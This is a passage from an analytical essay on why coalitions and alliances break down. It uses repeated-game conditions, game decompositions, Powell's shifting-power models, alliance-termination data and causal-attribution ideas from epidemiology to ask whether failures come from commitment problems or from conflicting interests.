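t − c ≤ F + (δ/(1 − δ))(c − p)

The left-hand side is the temptation. The right-hand side is the penalty plus the value of the future cooperation that the traitor would lose.

Take c = 3, t = 5, p = 1 and δ = 0.4, with no penalty. The temptation is 2. Future cooperation is worth (0.4/0.6) × 2, or about 1.33, so the deal falls short by about 0.67. A penalty of 0.67 would be just enough to save it. Lowering the payoff from betrayal from 5 to 4.33 would also save it, by making the members' interests less opposed without changing enforcement. The coalition would also hold if the members were more patient and δ rose to 0.5, or if life after a collapse became harder and p fell to 0. The member compares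 only the two totals, so the shortfall alone doesn't show whether there is too little enforcement or too much conflict.

Experiments suggest that people do respond to this condition. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. The participants played prisoner's dilemmas, most of them in repeated games that had a known chance of continuing after each round. That chance plays the part of δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette write g for the temptation divided by the gain from cooperation, which is (t − c)/(c − p) in the notation above, and show that without a penalty cooperation can sustain itself if

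δ ≥ g/(1 + g)

In the example, g is 1, so the threshold is 0.5. By their seventh repeated game, about 14 percent of people cooperated in the first round when the condition failed, compared with about 49 percent when it held.

Even where the condition held, about half did not cooperate. The condition leaves out the loss to a person who cooperates with a partner who doesn't. In one version of the experiment, g was 1 and δ was 0.75, well above the threshold, but someone who cooperated with a defector lost eight times as much as they would have gained from mutual cooperation. Very few people cooperated. They could have sustained an agreement if they had expected each other to keep it, so their failure resembles the stag hunt more than a commitment problem.

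### Measuring how far interests conflict

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed an index of conflict in 1970. As Hausken explains it, each party's best possible payoff and its payoff if they do not agree define a rectangle that contains every pair of demands the parties might make. The index is the fraction of this rectangle made up of demands that cannot both be met. If both parties can have their best payoffs at once, the index is zero.

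The two firms choosing a standard provide a simple illustration. The first can hope for 4 and gets 1 without an agreement, while the second can hope for 4 and gets 2. The rectangle is therefore 3 by 2, with an area of 6. The firms cannot both get more than 3, which puts a square with an area of 1 out of reach, so the index is 1/6. (This counts only the outcomes in the example and ignores agreements to toss a coin.)

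Now suppose failing to agree becomes worse for both firms, with payoffs of 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 2. Axelrod's index falls to 1/12, because the firms now have more to gain from a compromise. Hausken argues that conflict should rise instead. If a firm loses nothing by insisting on its own standard, its rival knows it will insist, and so gives way. If both firms would lose a lot by insisting, each has some hope that the other will back down, so each presses harder. Hausken's alternative measures depend on the product of four payoff differences, which here rises from 2 to 6.

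The two approaches lead to opposite answers because they measure different things. Axelrod's index describes how incompatible the parties' wishes are, while Hausken is trying to predict how often the parties will clash. Axelrod expected parties with less compatible wishes to clash more often, other things being equal. But when Malouf and Roth (1981) tested the index experimentally in *Disagreement in Bargaining*, it was good at predicting how long people took to agree and poor at predicting how often they failed to agree. This is only one experiment, but it gives some reason to doubt that conflicting interests alone can predict coalition failures.

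Other indices have related difficulties. In *Conflict Strength*, Majer, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2022) propose a coefficient for negotiation exercises that compares what people can gain by cooperating with what they can gain by competing. They deliberately leave out negotiators' outside alternatives. This is sensible for comparing exercises, because few include such alternatives, but in a repeated coalition they help determine p, and so whether a member will stay. Rossi's index runs from zero, when one outcome is best for everyone, to a maximum that Rossi calls full conflict. Rossi acknowledges that the index measures power as well as conflict, because it assumes that groups retaliate against each other. Retaliation also deters betrayal in a repeated coalition, so the index counts part of the enforcement as conflict.

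### Splitting a game into shared and opposed parts

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, measure conflict more directly. They show that any two-player game is the sum of a game in which the players always receive the same payoff and a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If A and B are the two players' payoffs,

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2)

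Their example is about two hot-dog vendors in a beach town, with 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and if they go to the same place they share the customers equally. If each chooses independently, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. If the second went to the airport instead, the first would make $600 and the second $80, raising their total from $400 to $680. The shared part of this outcome is half the total, or $340 each. The opposed part is the difference between what each vendor makes and that half, which is $260 for the first and −$260 for the second.

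Kalai and Kalai propose a fair division based on the same split. In the shared game, the vendors can earn at most $340 each. If both played the opposed game as well as they could, the first would win $100 from the second. The first vendor therefore gets $440 and the second gets $240, which means the first pays the second $160 to work at the airport. Kalai and Kalai point out that their solution requires binding agreements with side payments. Without such an agreement, the second vendor may spend the day at the airport and not be paid the $160. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a division for larger groups that gives the same result for two players.

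With a payoff of 0 added for a player who cooperates and is betrayed, the payoffs in the repeated coalition form a prisoner's dilemma. The split is as follows, with the first player's payoff first.

| What happens | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only the second betrays | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Only the first betrays | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
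| Both betray | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the players received only the shared part, each would do best to cooperate whatever the other did, as the shared-payoff argument implies. With only the opposed part, each would do best to betray the other.

The split makes sense only if the payoffs are in a common unit, such as money. Doubling all the second player's payoffs would not change either player's choices, but mutual cooperation would then give 3 and 6, and the opposed part would rise from zero to 1.5. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), which studies people who hand decisions over to agents, requires that a measure of how well players' preferences match should stay the same when the numbers change but the preferences do not. Kalai and Kalai's split fails this requirement, although that matters less for business partners who care only about money than for states or friends.

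Other ways of splitting a game can give very different answers. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) look only at what each player gains by changing his own action. Suppose both players get 0 if they both cooperate, 2 if only one betrays the other, and 3 if both do. Each player gains 2 by betraying someone who cooperates and 1 by betraying someone who betrays him, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the two players always receive the same payoff. Adding 3 to each player's payoff when the other cooperates and subtracting 2 when the other betrays him turns this game into the prisoner's dilemma. Candogan and colleagues treat this adjustment as nonstrategic because neither player can affect his own adjustment by his choice. On their split, the prisoner's dilemma therefore contains no conflict.

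"Conflict" here means that incentives go round in a circle. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so one of them always wishes he had chosen differently. In such games, according to *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025), a move that attracts one player always gives others a reason to move away. A third method, in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016), splits a game into four parts, one of which creates the same incentives as a game of pure conflict and also as a game of common interest. The paper's example is a game in which one strategy is always best, as betrayal is in the prisoner's dilemma, so part of the temptation to betray could be classed as either conflict or common interest.

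All these splits are mathematically sound. For coalitions, Kalai and Kalai's split is more useful than Candogan and colleagues' because it includes the effect of a betrayal on the person betrayed. But we have to choose a definition of conflict before we can say how much of it a coalition contains.

### Changing the amount of conflict

Suppose we multiply the opposed part of the prisoner's dilemma by a number λ and leave the shared part unchanged. Each player then gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 2.5 + 2.5λ and the cooperator gets 2.5 − 2.5λ. The payoffs for three values of λ are shown below.

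| λ | Both cooperate | Betraying a cooperator | Cooperating with a traitor | Both betray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

If λ is below 0.2, each player does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. Their interests still conflict somewhat, because each would rather be the traitor than the victim if only one of them cooperated, but neither is tempted to betray the other. If λ is above 0.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

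When λ is between 0.2 and 0.6, the players are in a game of chicken: each would rather betray a partner who cooperates, but would rather cooperate if the partner betrays. Whether this is a commitment problem depends on what the players expect to happen without an agreement. If both fear mutual betrayal, both would welcome a binding agreement to cooperate. But if λ is 0.4 and one player is confident that the other will cooperate, he expects 3.5 from betrayal and won't sign an agreement that gives him 3.

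*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) offers another measure that leads to the same threshold of 0.2. The measure is the least weight players would have to give the group's total payoff, on top of their own payoffs, for the group's best outcome to become stable. In this prisoner's dilemma it is 2. A player who adds twice the total to his own payoff values mutual cooperation at 3 + 2 × 6 = 15 and betrayal at 5 + 2 × 5 = 15, so he no longer gains by betraying his partner. This weight makes the shared part count five times as much relative to the opposed part, which is equivalent to setting λ at 0.2.

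The same measure can mislead about larger groups. Suppose each member can give up 1 unit to give every other member 2. The selfishness level is 1 in a group of two but only 1/19 in a group of eleven, because each member's contribution helps ten people. Yet a member who cares only about himself keeps 1 unit by not contributing in either group. If they meet once and nobody punishes those who don't contribute, a group of eleven selfish people will fail as surely as a group of two.

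One can also keep the opposed part as it is and shrink the shared part. In the original game, a binding promise to cooperate raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. Halving the shared part reduces the gain to 1, and removing it reduces the gain to zero. As the shared part shrinks to zero, the temptation to betray a cooperator rises from 2 to 2.5. The players therefore find it harder to trust each other as their interests become more opposed, but they also have less to gain from trust. When their interests are totally opposed, each would betray the other at once, but they have no commitment problem because a binding promise would gain them nothing.

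The effect of a given amount of conflict also depends on enforcement. When the opposed part is multiplied by λ, the temptation to break a deal is 2.5λ − 0.5. If the players meet only once and there is no penalty, neither is tempted when λ is at most 0.2. If they meet repeatedly and δ is 0.4, they can sustain cooperation until λ reaches about 0.73. Adding a penalty of 0.67 raises the limit to 1, which is the full prisoner's dilemma. A historian who knew that λ was 0.7 in an alliance would know a good deal about what the allies wanted, but to judge whether the alliance could last, the historian would also need to know how much the allies valued their future dealings and what penalty a traitor would have faced.

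## Should interests be judged when a coalition forms or when it breaks?

Anyone measuring how far two allies' interests conflict has to choose when to measure them. Suppose two lords hold a toll bridge together. In the first year they agree to share the tolls, which both prefer to fighting over the bridge. In the second year one of them breaks the agreement because he can now do better by force. Two observers could both have their facts right and still disagree about why the agreement failed. One who looks only at the day it was made sees two men who wanted the same deal but had no court to hold them to it, and will probably call the failure a commitment problem. One who looks only at the day it was broken sees that one lord wants to keep the agreement and the other wants to end it, and will probably call the failure a conflict of interest.

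They disagree because they have compared different things. On the first day the lords choose between a pact and no pact. On the last day one of them chooses between keeping the pact and breaking it. Hume's early farmer faces both choices within two days, welcoming mutual help on the first morning and staying at home on the second. But even on the first morning he would have preferred to be helped without repaying. Someone who judges interests only when a coalition forms can miss this kind of conflict, because they compare the deal only with having no deal. If they wait until the coalition breaks, they can overlook that both parties once wanted the deal and would have accepted a penalty for breaking it.

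A careful observer could have predicted the farmers' failure on the first morning. Other coalitions break because of something that happens later.

### What changes after the signing

Military alliances offer some evidence about what those later events are. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. They assume that leaders sign an alliance only if they expect its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, so some later change has to explain why they end it early. They therefore compared conditions in each year of an alliance with those in the year it was signed. Of the alliances studied, 180 ended early. Members broke 105 of these and replaced the other 75 with new agreements that had different main obligations.

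| Change | When Leeds and Savun count it | Rise in the risk of an early end |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A member's share of world capabilities is more than 10% above or below its share at signing | 88% |
| Domestic institutions | A member has moved at least 2 points on a scale of democracy or autocracy since signing | 53% |
| Outside threat | The threat to a member is more than 30% lower than at signing | 62% |
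| Outside partners | A member forms a new alliance with another state that year | 226% |

Leeds and Savun think the last of these figures is probably misleading, because a state that seeks a new partner may already be unhappy with the old one. The figure for outside threat is statistically significant only when the cut-off is 30 percent. All four figures also combine betrayals with renegotiations, and an alliance that its members replace by agreement has not failed. Still, it is fairly clear that alliances are more likely to end early after their members' circumstances change.

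Only the change in domestic institutions suggests that a member may have acquired new goals. Even then, the state's interests may depend on who governs it. Powell describes a ruling faction that goes to war because victory would make it more likely to stay in office. While it rules, the faction keeps most of what the country has, so it may prefer a large share of what remains after a war to a settlement its rivals might inherit. The country as a whole would do better to settle, and in Powell's model war does not occur if each state acts as a single party.

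A new partner changes a member's options without necessarily changing its goals. The seller in Klass's example wanted as much profit as possible before and after another firm offered $11, but the offer made the first buyer less attractive.

New information can have a similar effect, and it can also mislead an observer who looks at the partners' interests only late in the coalition. Partners sometimes discover that they wanted incompatible things all along. Their interests then appear to diverge on the day they learn this, although only their knowledge has changed. Powell makes a related point about opponents, noting that by 1939 Britain had grown more confident that it faced an adversary it would rather fight than satisfy.

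### An ally who will be stronger next year

A shift in power can break a coalition even if nobody changes goals, receives an outside offer or learns anything new. Suppose the bridge earns 1 in tolls in each of two years, and one lord is raising an army. He has a 0.2 chance of winning a fight in the first year and a 0.8 chance if the lords wait until the second. Fighting costs each lord 0.1, and whoever wins in the first year keeps the tolls for both years.

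The declining lord can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 from fighting at once, while the rising lord can expect 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. To keep the peace, the rising lord has to offer at least 1.5 in total. The first year's tolls are worth only 1, so even if he gives them all up, he has to promise at least 0.5 from the second year's tolls.

In the second year, the rising lord could get 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so he won't settle for less, and the declining lord can count on no more than 0.3. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to the declining lord, so he fights in the first year.

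| What happens | Declining lord | Rising lord |
|---|---|---|
| They fight in the first year | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| The rising lord promises 0.6 in the second year and pays it | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| The rising lord pays only what he would not fight over | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Both lords would prefer the deal in the middle row to war. But in the second year, the rising lord would have to accept 0.4 when he could take 0.7 by force. He would gain 0.3 by breaking the pact, so a court that could fine him slightly more than that would save it. Even 1.3 is a high estimate for the declining lord. He could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war in the second year, and a hard bargainer might leave him with no more than that.

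Neither lord's tastes change in this example. Each wants tolls and dislikes the losses from fighting, and each knows how the other weighs the two. The declining lord fights because he foresees the terms he would have to accept later to avoid being attacked, not because he fears that his ally will attack him.

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let w_D and w_R be what the declining and rising sides can get by fighting now, let w_R′ be what the rising side can get by fighting later, and let B be everything there is to divide over the whole period. If we ignore any discounting of the future, bargaining fails when

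w_R′ − w_R > B − (w_D + w_R)

The left-hand side is the growth in what the rising lord can secure by force, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The right-hand side is what the two lords save by not fighting, here 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The growth is larger than the saving, so the pact fails. If the rising lord's later chance of winning were only 0.6, or if fighting cost each lord 0.2 instead of 0.1, the two would be equal and the declining lord would be willing to keep the peace.

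In a later account of the same mechanism, Powell points out that loans, foreign aid and anything else that increases what the rising side can reliably hand over also ease the problem. If the rising lord could borrow 0.25 against his future tolls and give it to his ally in the first year, the declining lord would receive 1 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 1.55 and would prefer peace. The rising lord would have 0.45 left after repaying the loan, more than the 0.3 he expects from war. He would still need a way to make a binding promise, but to the lender instead of his ally.

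Powell finds the same pattern in models of domestic politics. In one, the poor govern and want to buy off a rich elite that could stage a coup. During an economic slump the elite has less to lose from a coup, and even abolishing taxes for the year may not be enough to prevent one. The poor would also have to promise low taxes in later years, but they would have no reason to keep that promise once the economy recovered and the elite could no longer threaten them. The elite therefore stages the coup during the slump. In another model, a political party that expects to lose office locks in a rigid policy, even though a flexible one would be more efficient.

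The deal itself may cause the shift in power. If one side gives up land, the other may become stronger and demand more. Powell explains that this need not lead to war if each small concession changes the balance only slightly, because the sides can keep adjusting. The danger comes from giving up something like a mountain pass, which makes its new owner much stronger all at once.

It is less clear how often any of this happens outside the models. Powell himself says that a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus may seem implausibly large, since a side that is falling behind can spend more on its army. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) make the more basic objection that the mechanism does not explain how fighting solves the problem. The bridge example assumes that a war in the first year also settles the second. If the rising lord could lose the first war and still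 come back stronger, the declining lord would get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting and then at most 0.3. That total of at most 1 is less than the 1.3 he would get from peace.

This assumption is often false. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended without a total military victory for either side. In their own model, a large, rapid shift in power is necessary for war but not sufficient. Peace fails when the sides cannot convince each other that they would fight on long enough after a surprise attack to make the attack a mistake. This is hard to do because each knows the other would want to settle as soon as possible.

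### Dividing the spoils

Victory over a common opponent can split a coalition without any change in its members' relative strength. Suppose three towns can defeat an army of bandits and take its treasure, worth 30, but only if all three fight. Each town must spend 9 on the campaign. If they divide the treasure equally, each receives 10 and comes out 1 ahead. But once the bandits are gone, any two towns can shut out the third and take 15 each.

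No town wants to shut out another before the battle, because two towns alone would lose, but afterward each is tempted to do so because it would gain 5.

If everyone can tell which town will be the victim, the coalition may never form. Perhaps two of the towns are neighbours and trust each other, while the third lies across the river. The two neighbours would gladly promise to share, but the third has no reason to believe them. It expects to spend 9 and receive nothing, so it doesn't join. The bandits keep the treasure, and each town ends up with 0 instead of 1.

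If each town is equally likely to be the victim, foreseeing the betrayal makes less difference. Each has a two-thirds chance of getting 15, which is worth 10 on average, the same as an equal share. As long as the towns care only about their average payoff, they will all join the campaign and defeat the bandits, knowing that the coalition will then fail when two of them cheat the third.

Now suppose that the struggle to shut out the third town destroys 6 of the treasure. The two winners get 12 each, which is still better than 10, so they shut it out anyway. But a two-thirds chance of 12 is worth only 8, and the campaign costs 9, so all three towns stay at home, even though each is equally likely to be the one shut out.

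If the bandits returned and two towns had only a 60 percent chance of holding the treasure against them, shutting out the third town would be worth 15 × 0.6 = 9 to each of the two, less than the 10 each would get from sharing. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* reports a similar pattern among coalitions that have won wars. Shifts in power between former partners make war between them more likely, but only if the side they defeated is not too powerful.

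The opponent therefore acts as a form of enforcement, because while it is present, a town that betrays the others also hurts itself. We can say that victory set the towns' interests against each other, or that it removed the enforcement that had kept the towns together. Both statements describe the same change in what a town gains by cheating.

Foresight can also protect a coalition, because members who could together remove another may have reason to fear each other. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin show in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) that under majority rule a ruling group of three can be self-enforcing, while a group of two generally cannot. Suppose three members of a junta have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and the stronger side always wins. Any two can remove the third, but the stronger of those two can then remove the weaker. The weaker member of any pair foresees this and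 refuses to join the plot, so all three stay in power.

In this case the junta survives because its members cannot make binding promises. If two of them could commit to sparing each other, they could remove the third. Better means of commitment can therefore help a small coalition betray a larger one.

This protection weakens when the outcome of a fight is uncertain. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, study three rulers who share the benefits of office in proportion to their power and can attack each other at any time, though the stronger side does not always win. In their model, two rulers may join forces even though both know they will turn on each other if they succeed.

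For example, suppose the rulers hold 40, 32 and 28 percent of the power, and each side's chance of winning a fight is proportional to the square of its strength. If the two weaker rulers attack the strongest, they have about a 69 percent chance of winning. If they win, the ruler with 32 percent then attacks the one with 28, who has about a 43 percent chance of surviving. The weakest ruler therefore has about a 30 percent chance of ending up with everything, slightly better than the 28 percent he receives in peace. If the stronger side always won, the weakest ruler would refuse to take part, because his partner would be certain to remove him afterward.

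Polborn and Polborn assume that the rulers cannot pay each other to keep the peace and that a ruler who decides not to attack can expect peace to last. With other assumptions, the weakest ruler might decide differently. But their result still shows that a coalition can form even when everyone expects it to end in betrayal.

### Changes that everyone saw coming

One could try to separate the two explanations by asking what the members expected when they signed. If they foresaw the change that later broke the coalition, the failure was a commitment problem, because they knew that one of them would be tempted to break the deal and lacked only a way to bind that member. If nobody foresaw the change, the failure was a conflict of interests, because the deal suited everyone given what they knew when they signed, and their interests diverged later when the facts changed.

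This rule has some support in practice, because when members foresee a change that will ruin the deal, they often don't make the deal, as with the two lords. If everyone had perfect foresight and acted sensibly, they would make only promises they were going to keep. A broken promise would therefore be a sign of a surprise, or at least of a risk that turned out badly.

The record of alliances fits this fairly well. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) finds that states kept their alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time, and were considerably more likely to break them if a member's power or way of making policy had changed since the signing. In *Terminating Alliances*, Leeds and Savun find that states are more likely to break an alliance opportunistically after changes that affect its value. But leaders may have expected some of the changes that scholars later measured.

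The rule also helps explain how members prepare for change. If they expect circumstances to change but do not know how, they can limit the length of the agreement or say when they will renegotiate it. About 70 percent of the alliances in Leeds and Savun's study either had a fixed term or set out conditions for ending them, and the risk of renegotiation was 168 percent higher for these than for the rest. If members can foresee the change itself, they may be able to make concessions in advance. *Alliances Commitment Problems War* (2021) describes how states planning an alliance can offer concessions to a rival whose position the alliance would weaken, as the negotiators over German unification did in 1990 with loans to the Soviet Union. Depending on the size and speed of the shift, such concessions may prevent a foreseen change from causing a commitment problem.

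The rule is much less useful when members foresee only a chance of change. Suppose the second lord has an even chance of raising his army, and his chance of winning a war stays at 0.2 if he fails. The lords agree that the first lord will take all the tolls in the first year and 0.8 in the second. If the second lord doesn't raise the army, both will keep the agreement, because the first lord would get only 0.7 by fighting and the second only 0.1. If he does raise it, he can get 0.7 by fighting, so he will leave the first lord with at most 0.3.

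The first lord can expect up to 1 + (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 1.55 from this agreement, more than the 1.5 from fighting at once. The second lord can expect at least 0.45, more than 0.3. They sign, the army appears and the second lord breaks his word. Both knew when they signed that there was an even chance of this. They had discussed it and hoped it would not happen, but it would be arbitrary to call it foreseen or unforeseen on either ground.

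Partners may also foresee different things. If the second lord had already secretly hired his soldiers when he signed, he expected the change but his ally did not. An observer applying the rule would then classify the same broken pact differently depending on whose expectations they used.

Some foreseen changes are also real changes of goals. Suppose two governments sign an agreement a year before an election that the opposition in one country is certain to win, and both know that the opposition rejects the agreement. They know when the change will come, but the new government's aims will still differ from the old one's. Under the rule, this would count as a commitment problem and not as a change of interest, which seems wrong.

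Enforcement still matters when a change comes as a surprise. Suppose a distant cousin unexpectedly leaves the second lord an army. A court strong enough to hold him to the pact could do so whether or not anyone had expected the bequest. Foresight affects whether the first lord signs the pact or fights at once, but not what would stop the second lord from breaking it.

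## Why can blame not be divided between two causes that are both needed?

The second lord breaks his pact because he can gain by fighting and no court can punish him for it. He would keep it if either he had nothing to gain or a court were strong enough to punish him. People who ask why the pact failed usually want to know which cause mattered more, or how much of the failure each one explains. Epidemiologists and geneticists have argued over similar questions for decades, because most diseases and traits also have several causes that work only in combination.

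### Two causes of a single failure

The but-for test counts something as a cause of a result if the result would not have happened without it. Both the lord's temptation and the lack of a court pass the test. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie thought this test was close to the core of our ordinary idea of a cause. But the test only determines whether each candidate is a cause, so it provides no way to rank two candidates that both pass.

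*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) explains how such causes fit together, using the example of a house fire that experts trace to a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no suitably placed sprinkler. But it was an indispensable part of one combination of conditions that was sufficient for a fire, as other combinations would also have been. Mackie calls such a part an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

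A coalition's failure has the same structure. Roughly, a coalition fails if there is

(a joint gain, a temptation and no enforcement) or (no terms that all would sign) or (some other mishap)

The temptation and the lack of enforcement are both INUS conditions within the first bracket. A commitment problem, as Powell defines it, is the whole bracket. Asking whether a coalition failed because of a commitment problem or a conflict of interest is therefore a bit like asking whether the house burned down because of a short-circuit next to some straw or because of the straw. It makes more sense to compare the conflict with the lack of enforcement, as the rest of this section does.

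Sometimes the but-for test finds too few causes. In one of Mackie's examples, lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp drops a burning cigarette there. The barn would have burned without the lightning, and also without the cigarette, so neither passes the test. The same is true if two members desert an alliance on the same night and either desertion would have destroyed it. Mackie thinks our ordinary concept of a cause gives no clear answer in such cases. Anyone who adds up but-for causes across many failures may therefore get a total below the number of failures. When causes work only in combination, the total is more likely to be too high.

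### Shares that add up to more than 100 percent

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model of disease that resembles Mackie's account. As *Educational note* explains, Rothman used the term "sufficient cause" for a combination of factors that inevitably produces a disease, and "component causes" for the factors in it. One disease can have several sufficient causes, and one factor can belong to more than one of them.

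Rothman and Greenland (2005) illustrate the problem in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Each year, 1 in 100,000 people who neither smoke nor drink develop the disease. The rate is 3 for people who only drink, 4 for people who only smoke and 12 for people who do both. Among people who do both, 9 of every 12 cases (75 percent) would not have occurred without smoking, and 8 of every 12 (67 percent) would not have occurred without drinking. These shares add up to 142 percent, although avoiding both habits would prevent only 11 of every 12 cases (92 percent). The total is too high because some cases required both habits and are counted in both shares.

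Rothman and Greenland point out that the shares of an outcome attributed to each of its causes have no upper limit on their total. *The causal pie model* illustrates this with an electric light, which needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a grid and a source of power. Each is responsible for 100 percent of the light, so together they account for 500 percent.

The same cancer can be due to both smoking and asbestos, so the shares of cancer due to different causes can overlap. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that workplace exposures caused as much as 40 percent of cancer. Some critics replied by adding up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and arguing that much less than 40 percent was left. The estimate may well have been too high, but as Rothman and Greenland explain, this argument against it fails because the shares can overlap.

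Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, describes the same mistake in how people read a famous table of the causes of cancer. Richard Doll and Richard Peto published the table in 1981, with best estimates that added up to 97 percent. They knew the shares could overlap and hoped nobody would add them, but people did. When Peto published nearly the same figures in 1985, he included a line that put the total at "200 or more".

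Now suppose a historian has a record of 100 coalition failures and knows far more about each than any real historian could.

| Failures | What went wrong | Would enforcement have prevented it? | Would aligned interests have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | There were no terms that all would sign | No | Yes |
| 55 | There was a joint gain, a temptation and no enforcement | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | Neither cause was at work | No | No |

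In a typical case among the 25, two towns wanted a league against bandits, but each would join only if its own general led the army, and each wrongly expected the other to give way. A court could not have helped, because they had no agreement for it to enforce. If they had not cared who led, they would have formed the league. The 55 are like Hume's farmers. In the other 20, partners who wanted the same thing and intended to keep their word failed through bad luck, such as waiting for each other at different bridges.

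Of the 100 failures, enforcement alone would have prevented 55 and aligned interests alone would have prevented 80. These add up to 135, but providing both would have prevented only 80. So even if a historian shows that conflicting interests were a cause of 80 percent of the failures, weak enforcement could still have been a cause of more than 20 percent.

### Zero, 55 or 69 percent

There are at least three reasonable ways to define the share of these failures that was due to commitment problems rather than conflicting interests, and they give different answers.

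If "rather than" means that conflicting interests played no necessary part, the answer is zero, because aligned interests would have prevented every failure that enforcement would have prevented. We learn very little about the coalitions from this, since a commitment problem requires a temptation, which nearly always comes from a conflict of interest. The exceptions are cases like the engineer and the nurse, who shared a goal but disagreed about wells and vaccines. If 3 of the 55 failures had been like theirs, the answer would have been 3 percent.

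Enforcement would have prevented 55 percent of the failures. This is the relevant figure for someone who is deciding whether to set up a court and cannot change what the partners want.

Partners had conflicting interests in 80 of the failures, and enforcement would have prevented 55 of those, or 69 percent. This figure would interest someone who expects future partners to want different things and wonders whether binding promises could keep them together. It is probably the closest to what people have in mind when they ask the question, but it is a share of these 80 cases, not of all failures. Conflicting interests were a cause in all 80, so the other 31 percent is not the share due to them.

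A historian could avoid the overlap by assigning one cause to each failure. If the 55 went under "commitment problem", the 25 under "conflict of interest" and the 20 under "other", the total would be 100. The Global Burden of Disease study similarly assigns each unit of lost health to a single immediate cause. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* traces this practice to the need to put one cause of death on each patient's record, and argues that it creates an illusion that the causes are independent. Aligned interests would have prevented 80 of the historian's failures, but a reader would naturally take the number to be the 25 listed under "conflict of interest".

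### When contributions can be separated

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) compares two building jobs to explain why only some joint work can be divided between the people who did it. If two men lay bricks side by side, we can measure each man's contribution to the wall by counting his bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and brick.

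Lewontin also separates two tasks that people tend to confuse. The first is finding which of two alternative causes lies behind a case, as when a doctor asks whether a patient's condition comes from a single rare gene or from many common ones. The second is dividing a result among causes that produced it together. The historian can do the first with the record of 100 failures, because the towns that could not agree on a general failed in a different way from Hume's farmers, and he can count how many coalitions failed in each way. But in each of the 55, the temptation and the lack of enforcement were both needed to produce the failure, so the blame cannot be divided between them.

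The philosopher Elliott Sober discussed this problem in 1988. When two forces act on a particle, its acceleration is the sum of the accelerations each force would produce alone, so we can say how much each contributed. But a corn plant's genes would produce no height without soil and water, so we can't divide its height between them in the same way. We can still ask how much taller the plant would have been with different genes or more fertiliser, but that is a question about a change, and the answer may depend on what else we assume. The 55 failures are like the corn, because neither temptation nor a lack of enforcement produces any failures without the other.

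Someone might object that perhaps blame can be divided, because payoffs add up. In the repeated coalition, a member stays loyal if the penalty plus the value of future cooperation is at least as large as the temptation, and all three are measured in the same unit.

Consider two alliances in which future cooperation is worth 1 to each member.

| | Temptation | Penalty | Margin of safety | Result |
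|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Northern alliance** | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.3 | Holds |
| **Southern alliance** | 2 | 0.4 | 1 + 0.4 − 2 = −0.6 | Fails |

The southern alliance's margin is lower by 0.9. Of this, 0.5 comes from a larger temptation and 0.4 from a smaller penalty, so the temptation accounts for five-ninths of the difference. We can divide the difference this way because the margin is a sum, like the number of bricks in the wall.

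Either difference alone would have been enough to make the northern alliance fail, as with the lightning and the cigarette. With the southern temptation and its own penalty, its margin would be −0.2 and it would fail. With the southern penalty and its own temptation, its margin would be −0.1 and it would also fail. So although the difference in temptation makes up five-ninths of the gap in the margin, it can't be assigned five-ninths of the failure. Even the split of the margin depends on which alliance the southern one is compared with. The southern alliance differs from one with a temptation of 1.9 and a penalty of 1 by 0.1 in temptation and 0.6 in penalty, so in that comparison the temptation would account for only a seventh of the gap.

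### A cause that never varies

Most researchers compare many cases and ask how much of the variation each factor explains, rather than trying to divide blame within a single case. That question is reasonable, but a factor that never varies explains none of the variation, even if every case depended on it.

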